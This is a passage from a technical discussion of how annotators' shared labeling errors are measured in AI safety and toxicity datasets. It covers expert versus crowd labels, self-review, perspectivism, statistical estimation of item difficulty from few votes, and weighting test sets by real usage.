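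Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 annotators in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups defined by age and ethnicity. Every annotator labeled every conversation, so differences in vote share between conversations can't come from different people labeling them. The researchers then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 votes per conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

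The expert labels came from in-house trust and safety staff who write the guidelines for annotators. One expert labeled each conversation, and five others verified the label. This is weaker evidence than six separate labels, because a reviewer may approve a defensible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The experts and the crowd's majority gave different labels to 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". In the remaining 4 percent, it was the other way around.

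A large vote of crowd annotators is correct by definition if the majority label is the reference, but wrong about a third of the time if the expert label is. Adding annotators wouldn't fix these errors, because the crowd as a whole leans toward the wrong answer on those conversations, and a larger sample would reproduce that answer more reliably.

By the experts' standard, most of the majority's mistakes are missed harms. The researchers tried to include equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If half the expert labels are "unsafe", the published percentages imply that the majority missed about 60 percent of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged about 8 percent of the safe ones. The overall error rate of 34 percent wouldn't apply to ordinary chatbot traffic, where far fewer conversations are attempts to provoke the chatbot.

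The expert labels could themselves be wrong. Later work by Oesterling and colleagues looked for reasons why individual DICES annotators disagreed with them. They fitted a short list of rules to each annotator's labels and compared it with a list fitted to the expert labels. A rule might mark a reply unsafe when certain topics and behaviors occur together.

Some annotators misunderstood the task and labeled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging an offensive remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either case. Oesterling and colleagues think the annotators who objected to changing the subject had a point.

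These three patterns can't explain most of the gap between the experts and the crowd. All three make annotators stricter than the experts, but the crowd was more lenient in 30 of the gap's 34 percentage points. The analysis wasn't designed to explain leniency. Its rules can only count toward an "unsafe" label, and the researchers looked for rules that annotators used and experts didn't. The crowd may have missed harms that the experts recognized, or the experts may have enforced company rules that ordinary users don't care about, and the votes are consistent with either explanation.

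Experts can also disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same rubric for eight aspects of safety and quality. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when the ratings barely depend on which reply is being rated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum acceptable value.

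The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. On one aspect their agreement was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203. Random carelessness would produce values near zero, so the negative value suggests they were applying different standards. In interviews, they described approaches that were each consistent but incompatible with one another. Their priorities included preventing immediate danger, keeping the person engaged and taking account of culture.

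If one psychiatrist's ratings became the reference, many of the other two's considered judgments would count as errors, and choosing a different psychiatrist would change which ones. The scores were on graded scales, so they don't translate directly into values of θ(x), but they are a reason not to treat expert labels as an oracle just because experts provided them. DICES has only one expert's verified label, so nobody can check how often another expert would have chosen differently.

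### Asking annotators to review their own labels

Annotators could also decide which of their own labels were mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VARIERR NLI*. Their dataset covers natural language inference, not harm. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither.

Four annotators labeled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation.

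In one item, the passage says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the statement follows from the passage, apparently after confusing cents with dollars. On review, all four annotators rejected this label, including the one who gave it. A second annotator had called the statement a contradiction and later changed their mind, but two of the other three still found the explanation for that label convincing. The reference label would therefore differ depending on whether it was based on the annotator's own review or on their peers' judgment.

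Annotators stood by 88.6 percent of their own explanations, and a majority of their peers accepted 82.8 percent. In 37.6 percent of the items, at least one annotator judged a label of their own to be an error. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after removing labels that annotators rejected in their own work, and 0.69 after removing those that peers rejected. Even after self-review, items had 1.5 accepted labels on average. So some of the disagreement came from mistakes that annotators could recognize, but much of it didn't.

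In self-review, an annotator who misreads a passage twice will approve their own mistake. Self-review is particularly weak at finding errors that several annotators share, since a misreading that came naturally to all of them may do so again. Showing annotators one another's explanations makes mistakes easier to notice, but they may then give way to an argument only because it is well put.

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) applied a similar review to toxic language. Three annotators read Reddit comments in their original threads and recorded what each comment implied, including whom it was about and whether it attributed bad behavior or a bad nature to them. They then went over their disagreements, corrected their own errors, and classified the disagreements that remained.

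Depending on the question, annotators originally gave identical answers for 34 to 82 percent of the comments. Agreement rose to at least 72 percent on every question once the researchers allowed for corrected errors and for different answers that were equally correct. One commenter accused President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism and hoped that Turks would see an earthquake in Turkey as God's punishment, while doubting that it was. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded bad behavior by Erdoğan, both of which the comment implies. In most of the remaining disagreements, annotators considered each other's readings defensible but didn't share them.

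This evidence is closer to harm labels than the language-inference data, but it doesn't test the yes-or-no label itself. The review covered only 47 of the 499 English comments, all of which the annotators had agreed were potentially toxic. The English annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of just 0.35 on whether a comment might be toxic, and the review left those disagreements out. The annotators also classified their own disagreements, and may have been generous toward their own readings.

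### How the reference label can make difficulty disappear

In the language-inference data, the choice of reference label determines whether items appear to differ in difficulty. Chew and colleagues analyzed the same 500 items twice. They first counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, which was the label that received the most approving judgments in the review. They then counted an explanation as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it.

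Both analyses used logistic regression to estimate how much the chance of error varied between items and between annotators. The estimates are variances in the log-odds of an error, so they aren't values of Var(θ), which is a variance in the probability itself. The last two rows of the table below convert them into probabilities. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published estimates, for items or annotators one standard deviation below and above the average.

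| | Consensus as reference | Annotator's own review as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Variance between annotators | 0.09 | 1.41 |
| Chance of error on an easier and a harder item* | 9% and 32% | 7% and 8% |
| Chance of error for a more and a less reliable annotator* | 14% and 23% | 2% and 21% |

When the consensus is the reference, some items are much harder than others and the annotators are fairly similar. With self-review as the reference, the items are almost equally difficult and the annotators differ widely. Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, errors are independent when items are equally difficult, so annotators seem to have a strong tendency to share mistakes when their labels are judged against the consensus, and almost none when the same labels are judged by self-review.

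Ambiguity also has opposite effects on the two measures. On items where the annotators had accepted more than one label as valid, the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds of an annotator rejecting their own explanation were about a third lower. The first result follows partly from how ambiguity is defined, since an item with two accepted labels will usually have someone outside the consensus. The second result shows that annotators were, if anything, more comfortable with their own answers on the items where others had answered differently.

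There are several reasons not to apply these numbers to harm labels. The task was language inference, and the items came from a collection chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Four people are too few to estimate reliably how much annotators vary. Chew and colleagues also scored each label against the consensus in two ways and entered both scores as repeated measurements. Because the two scores usually match, this could make errors look more concentrated on particular items than they are. The self-review analysis used only one score per label.

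The formula for the rate of coincident errors, (pA + pB − d)/2, assumes that each item has a single correct label. Self-review instead compares each annotator's label with that annotator's own considered judgment, so two annotators can disagree and both be right, or agree and only one be wrong. The disagreement rate then can't be used to calculate how often both are wrong.

### When a dissenting vote may not be an error

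Some researchers think harm labels should work this way. On their view, often called perspectivism, a person who finds a comment hateful when most others don't may be accurately reporting how it affects them. Counting that vote as an error treats the majority's experience as the correct one. Zhang and colleagues also raise the possibility that a comment has no single correct label, in which case its difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense is undefined.

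DICES contains disagreements that fit this view. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responds warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Oesterling and colleagues found that Millennial annotators considered this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Annotators also split by education over a reply about drinking tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice. Those with a college education labeled it unsafe, while those with less education labeled it safe. It is hard to say that either side made a mistake rather than wanting different things from a chatbot.

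But votes can still be mistaken under perspectivism. Zhang and colleagues separate disagreement that would shrink if annotators had more context, expertise or time from disagreement that would remain. An annotator who doesn't recognize a slur or who clicks the wrong button hasn't expressed a perspective. A vote count can't separate the two kinds of disagreement. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to tell sincere differences of belief in DICES from carelessness and badly designed questions.

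Labeling teams can also be wrong on perspectivist terms. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the probability that an average reader would find a comment toxic. Suppose 60 percent of readers would, but two teams recruited through the same website include few of the people the comment insults. If both teams report that most readers wouldn't mind, they make the same mistake about readers. This is still a coincident error, even though no individual annotator misjudged the comment.

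A written policy is a more direct way to decide which votes are mistakes. Annotators judge whether a comment breaks a particular rule instead of whether it is harmful, so they can be wrong whatever their values. If a policy bans a slur even in quotations, an annotator who allows a quotation containing it has made an error, however sensible the exception seems to them. The DICES annotators who judged the user instead of the chatbot were also wrong, because their instructions were to judge the chatbot.

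For training data and content moderation, this is usually the right standard, since developers and platforms need to know whether their rules are being followed. But no policy covers every case. DICES annotators split over chatbots that changed the subject, partly because the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues point out that filling such a gap often means choosing between values, so a disagreement that seems to come from vague wording may actually be about what should count as harm. Detailed instructions may not settle it either, since the three psychiatrists had a shared rubric and still rated the same replies very differently.

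If a policy is the standard, θ(x) is the probability that an annotator misapplies the policy to item x, and a coincident error is a misapplication that two teams share. If the policy gives no answer for an item, there is no reference label, and a vote can't count as a mistake until someone decides what the policy should say.

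## Estimating the spread of difficulty from a limited number of votes

Once every item has a reference label, each vote is either right or wrong, and the obvious estimate of an item's difficulty is the fraction of its votes that are wrong. Most harm datasets have only three to five votes per item, so this estimate is very rough. When researchers calculate how much difficulty varies between items, the errors in these estimates inflate the result rather than cancelling out.

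### Why raw vote fractions exaggerate the spread

Suppose three annotators vote on each of 1,000 comments, and every comment has θ = 0.2. Since no comment is harder than another, Var(θ) is zero and errors are independent. Chance alone would still produce roughly these results:

| Wrong votes out of three | Number of comments | Apparent difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 0 |
| 1 | 384 | 0.33 |
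| 2 | 96 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |

Half the comments look easy, and about a tenth seem too hard for most annotators. The fraction of annotators who err on a comment has a variance of 0.053 across comments. Using this variance as Var(θ) in the Eckhardt–Lee formula would imply that two annotators both err on 0.04 + 0.053, or 9.3 percent, of comments, when the true figure is 4 percent.

In general, when each item has n votes from randomly chosen annotators,

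variance of the fractions = Var(θ) + (average of θ(1 − θ)) / n.

The last term is sampling noise. In the example it is 0.16/3, which accounts for the whole 0.053. With 100 votes per comment it would be 0.0016.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses coins to show how to separate real variation from noise. If many coins are flipped twice each, and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be fair, because a mixture of biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Yet estimating each coin's bias from its fraction of heads would put half the coins at 0 or 1. The number of matching pairs shows how much the coins differ, even though two flips reveal almost nothing about a single coin.

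### Counting pairs and triples of errors

The same idea gives a simple correction for votes. If k of an item's n votes are wrong, the proportion of pairs of votes in which both are wrong is

k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Any two annotators both get the item wrong with probability θ², so the proportion of pairs in which both are wrong is an unbiased estimate of θ²: it equals θ² on average over repeated samples. Squaring k/n, the fraction of wrong votes, gives an estimate that is too high on average because it also pairs each vote with itself, and a wrong vote always matches itself.

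In the example, a comment with two wrong votes scores 1/3 and a comment with three wrong votes scores 1. The total is 96 × 1/3 + 8 = 40, or 0.04 per comment. Subtracting p², also 0.04, leaves a spread of zero, which is correct.

The average score over all items estimates how often two annotators are both wrong, and subtracting p² gives Var(θ). When the true spread is small, the estimate will sometimes be slightly negative by chance. Items can have different numbers of votes, as long as each has at least two and the number doesn't depend on how the votes turned out. A platform that asks for more votes whenever the first few disagree breaks that condition.

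For three annotators, the corresponding estimate of θ³ is k(k − 1)(k − 2) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)). It requires at least three votes, because two votes cannot show three people making the same mistake. Tian and colleagues prove that n votes per item can reveal the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, but nothing further, however many items there are. Two votes per item are therefore enough to measure how often two annotators make the same mistake. Three votes are enough to measure how often three annotators do, and also how often a majority vote of three fails, since that rate depends only on the averages of θ² and θ³.

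### The beta-binomial model

To predict how larger groups will behave, researchers must assume a shape for the difficulty function. They often use the beta distribution, a family of curves over the range 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The beta-binomial model assumes that each item's θ comes from a beta distribution and that annotators err independently with probability θ.

In *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this model for separately written programs. Their method for predicting a system's reliability can use either measured failures or a chosen distribution such as the beta-binomial.

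In this model the mean error rate is p = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two annotators' errors is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). An error rate of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.3 give α ≈ 0.23 and β = 2.1. The chance that two annotators both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.037.

The chance that three annotators all err is 0.037 × (α + 2)/(α + β + 2), or about 0.019. If errors were independent, the chance would be 1 percent for two annotators and 0.1 percent for three, so the model's probabilities are 3.7 and 19 times as high. The ratio is larger for three annotators because each error is further evidence that the item is hard. An annotator has a 10 percent chance of erring on a random item, a 37 percent chance if one other annotator got it wrong, and a 52 percent chance if two others did.

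The model also gives better estimates for individual items than raw fractions do. If three annotators all get a comment wrong, its estimated difficulty is (α + 3)/(α + β + 3), or 0.61, not 1. If all three get it right, the estimate is 0.04, not 0. Both estimates are closer to the average than the raw fractions are because three votes are weak evidence.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted curves of this kind to harm votes. The two parameters were 1.37 and 1.33 for a dataset of toxic comments, and 6.08 and 2.88 for D3code, a dataset of offensive language with annotators from 21 countries. The formula for ρ gives a correlation between two votes on the same item of about 0.27 for the toxic comments and 0.10 for D3code. Like kappa, these correlations are between votes, not errors, so they don't show whether annotators share mistakes.

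### What the curve can get wrong above 0.5

Very different difficulty functions can produce the same results for pairs of annotators. The invented datasets below all have a 10 percent error rate, and in each, two annotators both err on 3.7 percent of items.

| | 73% of items have θ = 0, 27% have θ = 0.37 | Beta curve | 97% of items have θ = 0.07, 3% have θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators all wrong | 1.4% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
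| Majority of three wrong | 8.4% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Majority of a very large group wrong | 0% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Two votes per item are not enough to tell these datasets apart. A large enough group would label every item in the first dataset correctly, but in the last, every annotator gets the same 3 percent of items wrong, so adding annotators would not correct those labels. The first dataset has the highest error rate when three annotators vote and the lowest when very many do.

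The part of the curve that matters most is the region above θ = 0.5, where most annotators are wrong and adding voters makes the result worse. Goseva-Popstojanova and Grnarov (1995), in *Performability Modeling of N Version Programming Technique*, observe that only failures in this region limit what voting can achieve. A fitted curve is also least reliable there, because few items fall in the region. The easy items largely determine the fit, and the estimate above 0.5 then depends mostly on the shape assumed for the curve.

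That shape may be wrong for harm labels. A beta curve can rise at 0, at 1 or at both, or have a single hump in between. It can't combine a large group of easy items near 0 with a small cluster at 0.8, the pattern one would expect if annotators labeled most content well but nearly always missed a particular coded slur. A fitted curve would spread the cluster over a wide range of difficulties. And if the majority vote is the reference label, θ never exceeds 0.5, so any part of the fitted curve above 0.5 comes entirely from the assumed shape.

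Researchers can estimate the distribution without assuming its shape. *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) describes a maximum-likelihood method that considers every possible distribution between 0 and 1 and picks the one that makes the observed votes most probable. Tian and colleagues match the averages of θ, θ² and so on. They show that, with enough items, halving the error in the estimated distribution takes twice as many votes per item with their method and four times as many with raw fractions. With three votes per item, many distributions fit the votes equally well, and neither method can identify the right one.

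### What a hundred votes per item show

One way to check conclusions from a few votes is to collect many more. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did this with ChaosNLI, a dataset of 100 new votes for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets.

Two of those datasets, SNLI and MNLI, had five original votes per item. Nie and colleagues relabeled only items where exactly three of the five votes agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25 percent of the relabeled SNLI items and 32 percent of the MNLI ones.

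The changes come to 3.8 and 5.1 percent of the full sets, which have about 10,000 items each. These figures leave out any changes among the items where four or five annotators had agreed, because Nie and colleagues didn't collect 100 votes on those. Some of those majorities might have changed too, but close votes are much more likely to change. On a yes-or-no harm question, if 60 percent of the population would call a comment harmful, a random group of five will reach the opposite majority 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent of the time if 90 percent would call it harmful.

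Selecting disputed items also distorts the spread of difficulty, because it removes the easy items that the hard ones should be compared with. Nie and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and rises as votes divide more evenly. Average entropy was 0.80 on the disputed SNLI items, compared with 0.31 in a pilot study of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. On the third dataset, which they relabeled in full, items tended to be either very clear or very uncertain, whereas the selected SNLI and MNLI items formed a single peak. Nie and colleagues expected the complete datasets to have a second peak among the clear items.

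Reusing the votes that determined the selection makes the distortion worse. Suppose a researcher selects harm items with a 3–2 split and takes the majority as the reference label. Every item then has two wrong votes out of five, so p = 0.4. The pair estimate is 2/20 = 0.1 for every item, and subtracting p² = 0.16 gives a spread of −0.06. A variance can't be negative. The negative value comes from reusing the votes rather than from chance, so adding more items selected the same way wouldn't change it. New votes would allow a valid estimate for the disputed items, but not for the full dataset.

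### How many votes are enough

The number of votes needed depends on what they are for. In *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021) cite earlier findings that three to ten annotators are enough to identify the most common label, but they consider that far too few to show how opinion is distributed.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on ChaosNLI using 3 to 100 votes per item. With ten votes, the models achieved 91 percent of the possible improvement in predicting how votes divide, but only 74 percent in predicting which items people disagree about. Improvement in predicting disagreement took 20 to 50 votes to level off.

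The entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for twenty. These figures are slightly too high because the smaller samples came from the same 100 votes. Kohli found a similar pattern on DICES-990, a set of 990 chatbot conversations with about 70 safety votes each. Three votes gave 90 percent of the improvement in predicting how votes divide, but only 62 percent of the improvement in predicting where people disagree.

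Other recent work gives different numbers because it addresses different questions. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measures polarization, or how far annotators split into opposing camps. Its estimates improved little beyond 20 annotators per item, and some uncertainty remained no matter how many were added. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It uses three votes per item and recommends at least 100 items, because models that passed with 300 items usually passed with about 100.

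Comparing two AI models against human votes is more demanding. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that even five to ten votes per item were too few for many common measures. For a fixed total number of votes, collecting as many as 100 per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than collecting fewer votes on more items.

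*Forest vs Tree* shows that the choice of measure affects both how many votes are needed and how many to collect per item. In its simulations of toxicity votes, comparing majority labels needed 2,500 votes in total and worked best with one vote per item. Comparing full vote distributions needed only 1,000 votes but worked best with 120 per item. That leaves about eight comments, which may be enough in a simulation but could hardly represent the variety of toxic language.

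None of these studies estimates Var(θ), which calls for a different balance between the number of items and the number of votes per item. Var(θ) describes the whole collection of items, so estimating it doesn't require precise estimates for individual items. The table below shows the expected uncertainty for different ways of dividing 3,000 votes. The calculations use different annotators for every item and the beta-binomial example, in which two annotators both err on 3.7 percent of items.

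| Votes per item | Items | Standard error of the 3.7% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.49 percentage points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.49 percentage points |
| 5 | 600 | 0.54 percentage points |
| 10 | 300 | 0.67 percentage points |
| 100 | 30 | 1.87 percentage points |

For a fixed total number of votes, two or three votes per item work best, and using 100 makes the estimate almost four times less precise. Three are better than two because they also provide information about triples without reducing precision. If reference labels come from expensive experts, it may be better to use fewer items with more votes each, because every new item needs a new expert label.

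Finding the items that most annotators get wrong takes many votes per item. An item with θ = 0.4 has a wrong majority in 32 percent of five-vote samples, 13 percent of twenty-vote samples and about 2 percent of hundred-vote samples. With few votes, many items that appear to have θ above 0.5 will actually be below it. A sensible design would therefore collect three votes on many items and a hundred on a random subset of them.

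### When the same people label everything

So far, we have assumed that each vote comes from a new, randomly chosen annotator. In practice, a few people often label the whole dataset, each with their own habits. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller point out that the Eckhardt–Lee model treats programs and inputs symmetrically. Applied to labels, this means the mathematics that describes how items vary in difficulty also describes how annotators vary in reliability.

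Suppose half the items in a dataset are harmful. Half the annotators in the population are lenient, miss 30 percent of the harmful items at random and never flag a harmless one. The other half are strict, flag 30 percent of the harmless items at random and never miss a harmful one. Every annotator has an error rate of 15 percent. Every item also has θ = 0.15, because half the population mislabels it 30 percent of the time and the other half never does. The spread of difficulty is therefore zero, and two annotators chosen at random both err on 2.25 percent of items, the rate expected if their errors were independent.

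But if only two people label the whole dataset, the result depends on who they are. Two lenient annotators are both wrong on 4.5 percent of items, and so are two strict ones. A lenient and a strict annotator are never both wrong on the same item. Labeling another million items wouldn't bring any of these pairs' rates closer to the population average of 2.25 percent. Nor could you detect the problem by comparing the annotators' individual error rates, because they are all the same.

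Annotators also make careless mistakes. Nie and colleagues screened and trained their annotators and kept testing them on items with more than 95 percent agreement, but accuracy on those items still leveled off at about 92 percent. Slips that are equally likely on every item raise the error rate without making errors more concentrated. In the earlier invented example of 90 open threats and 10 veiled insults, both teams mislabeled the same comment ten times as often as independence predicts. If annotators also carelessly mislabeled 8 percent of the open threats, these shared errors would be only three times as common as predicted, even though the share of comments that both teams got wrong would rise slightly, from 6.4 to 7.0 percent. A low ratio of observed to predicted shared errors can therefore reflect careless labeling, so researchers should always report the absolute rate of shared errors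 beside it.

Asking the same annotator again reveals slips, but it can't replace asking someone else. If 30 percent of people consistently misread a joke, two different people will both misread it 9 percent of the time, while two votes from one person will both be wrong 30 percent of the time. Counting repeated votes as votes from different people would therefore make shared errors on that item look more than three times as common as they are.

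A common way to estimate uncertainty is the bootstrap, in which researchers draw random samples from their own data, with replacement, and see how much the result varies. If they resample only the items, they measure how the result might change with different content but the same annotators. To draw a conclusion about annotators in general, they also have to resample the annotators. Homan and colleagues mention one method that does this, the pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples the rows and columns of the table of votes independently.

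Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters when comparing two AI models. On DICES-350, where every annotator labeled every conversation, they compared the models' accuracy using 5,000 votes. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, was 0.019 when they ignored who cast each vote and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In a dataset of toxic comments, the same people labeled all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for the batches raised the number of votes needed for a significant result on accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

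These tests concern differences between models, so the figures don't apply directly to Var(θ), but the problem is the same. DICES-350 has tens of thousands of votes, but they all come from the same hundred or so people judging the same 350 conversations, so they carry far less information than as many votes from different people on different conversations would. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit the annotator identifiers this analysis requires.

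When estimating coincident errors, a bootstrap must leave out pairs made up of the same annotator drawn twice, because that person's votes will always match. With only five annotators drawn with replacement, these make up a fifth of all pairs on average. In the beta-binomial example, including them would raise the apparent rate of coincident errors from 3.7 to 5.0 percent.

### Adjusting for the usage distribution

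An estimate that is exactly right for a test set can still be wrong for the system in use, because researchers often add extra harmful or disputed items that would be too rare in a random sample. If a platform has easy comments with θ = 0.01 and hard ones with θ = 0.4, a test set with extra hard comments will have a different spread of difficulty from the platform.

| | Normal use | Balanced test set | Hard comments only |
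|---|---|---|---|
| Easy comments | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| Hard comments | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean error rate | 1.8% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Independence prediction | 0.03% | 4.2% | 16% |
| Both annotators wrong | 0.33% | 8.0% | 16% |
| Ratio of actual to predicted | 10.4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Correlation between errors | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0 |

The annotators and the difficulty of each comment are the same throughout, and only the mix of comments changes. In normal use, coincident errors are about ten times as common as independence predicts. In the balanced test set, they are only 1.9 times as common as independence predicts, but they occur about 24 times as often as in normal use. Applying the test set's ratio to the platform would therefore greatly underestimate how concentrated the errors are, while applying its absolute rate would greatly overestimate how many there are.

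Like the ratio, the correlation between errors is different for the hard comments alone than in normal use, but it changes in the opposite direction. Errors are independent among the hard comments, even though those comments account for 97 percent of all coincident errors in normal use.

The remedy is to divide the items into kinds, estimate the error rate and the rate of coincident errors for each kind, and weight both by how often each kind occurs in use. In this example, the error rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.0178, and the rate of coincident errors is 0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.4² = 0.0033. Subtracting 0.0178² from the second rate gives a Var(θ) of 0.0030. Averaging the spread within each kind would give zero, because all the variation is between easy and hard comments.

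With this adjustment, an unrepresentative test set can be an advantage. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain only about 20 hard ones, while a balanced set has 500, which gives a much more precise estimate of their difficulty. Goseva-Popstojanova and Grnarov use a similar approach for software, grouping inputs that behave alike and weighting each group by how often it occurs.

The weights need to be accurate, however. If hard comments make up 1 percent of normal use instead of 2, the rate of coincident errors falls by almost half, to 0.17 percent. The hard comments in the test set must also be as difficult as those on the platform, which is doubtful if researchers chose them because earlier annotators disagreed. Weighting also can't account for kinds of harm missing from the test set.

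Goseva-Popstojanova and Grnarov warn that rare inputs contribute little to the overall failure rate even when handling them correctly is crucial, so they recommend a separate usage distribution for each level of criticality. For harm labels, that would mean reporting the rate of coincident errors on credible threats of violence separately, rather than averaging it with the rate on millions of harmless comments.

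## How much disagreement varies across harm cases

In one published test, two annotators would disagree about hate speech on fewer than 2 conversations in 100. In another, two annotators disagreed on more than a quarter of the chatbot answers they checked for harm to disabled people. Some kinds of harm may be that much harder to judge, but the tests also differed in how the researchers chose the items, what they asked annotators and how much guidance they gave, and any of these can change the disagreement rate.

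Few of these datasets have reference labels, so most of the figures show how often annotators disagree, not how often they are wrong.

### Civil Comments and Wikipedia

Civil Comments is a dataset of about 2 million comments that people posted on a commenting platform between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw, a Google unit, published it for a contest in detecting toxic language. At least three people voted on each comment, and some comments have hundreds of votes or more. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, kept only the comments with ten or more votes, about 388,000 of them, and scored the disagreement on each as

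1 − 2 × |v(x) − 0.5|.

The disagreement score is twice the minority's share of the vote, so it is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes split evenly. Most of the comments scored between 0.4 and 0.8. With ten votes, that means two to four people disagreed with the rest. If the vote shares match the views of annotators in general, two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about such a comment 32 to 48 percent of the time.

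Wikipedia Detox, a similar dataset of Wikipedia comments, has much less disagreement. Most of its comments score below 0.1, meaning the chance of disagreement is under 10 percent. Villate-Castillo and colleagues left it out of their experiments partly because it has too few disputed comments for a model to learn from.

The gap is weak evidence about the two websites, because the ten-vote filter changed the makeup of the Civil Comments sample. The share of comments that a majority of annotators labeled toxic rose from 8 percent before filtering to 39 percent after. The published counts imply that roughly nine in ten toxic comments passed the filter, compared with about one in eight of the others, so toxic comments were more likely to get extra votes, whatever the rule for assigning them was.

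With only ten votes per comment, chance also affects the results. Suppose every filtered comment had a true vote share of 0.4 and received ten votes. About 75 percent would have disagreement scores between 0.4 and 0.8, and 37 percent would be labeled toxic if ties counted as toxic. Both figures are close to what Villate-Castillo and colleagues found, so we can't tell from their summary whether the filtered comments differ in their true vote shares.

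The filtered comments do differ from the rest of the dataset, though. Only about 1 percent of the comments with fewer than ten votes have a toxic majority, but more than a quarter would if their true vote share were also 0.4. So vote shares in Civil Comments vary from comment to comment, and the high scores apply to a disputed fifth of the dataset.

### Graded ratings of toxicity and hate speech

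Some researchers ask annotators how harmful a comment is instead of asking for a yes or no. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) analyzed three datasets of such ratings in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. The largest, from Kumar and colleagues (2021), has about 106,000 comments, usually with five ratings each on a five-point toxicity scale. The second, a hate speech dataset from Kennedy and colleagues (2020), has three levels. Zhang and Çöltekin dropped its comments with fewer than four ratings, which left 5,990 with about 11 ratings each. The third, from Sap and colleagues (2020), has about 36,000 posts, with around four ratings each on a three-level offensiveness scale.

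Annotators gave differing ratings to about 85 percent of the comments in the Kumar dataset, but a five-point scale gives people many ways to differ. If 70 percent of people would rate a comment 0 and the other 30 percent would rate it 1, five annotators would give differing ratings 83 percent of the time. Yet nobody in this example considers the comment more than slightly toxic, and all five annotators would probably say no if asked a yes-or-no question.

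To find comments on which people hold opposite views, Zhang and Çöltekin calculated an "opposition index":

2 × (the smaller of the shares giving low and high ratings) × (1 − the share giving middle ratings).

The disagreement score is 1 when half the annotators choose the low end of the scale and half choose the high end, and 0 when at least one end gets no votes. Relatively few items scored close to 1. One post that scored fairly high objects to men who call their girlfriends degrading names. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive, perhaps because it repeats the words it condemns.

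Zhang and Çöltekin also trained models to predict, from the text alone, how much the ratings of a comment would vary. On unseen comments, predicted and actual variance correlated at about 0.3 for the Kumar dataset and up to 0.45 for hate speech. This is some of the best evidence that part of the disagreement comes from the cases themselves, because the text would predict nothing if disagreement depended only on which annotators happened to get a comment.

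The rest of the variation isn't necessarily due to the annotators, because a variance calculated from four or five ratings is very noisy, and no model can predict that noise. The hate speech dataset has the most ratings per item and the highest correlation, which fits this explanation, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

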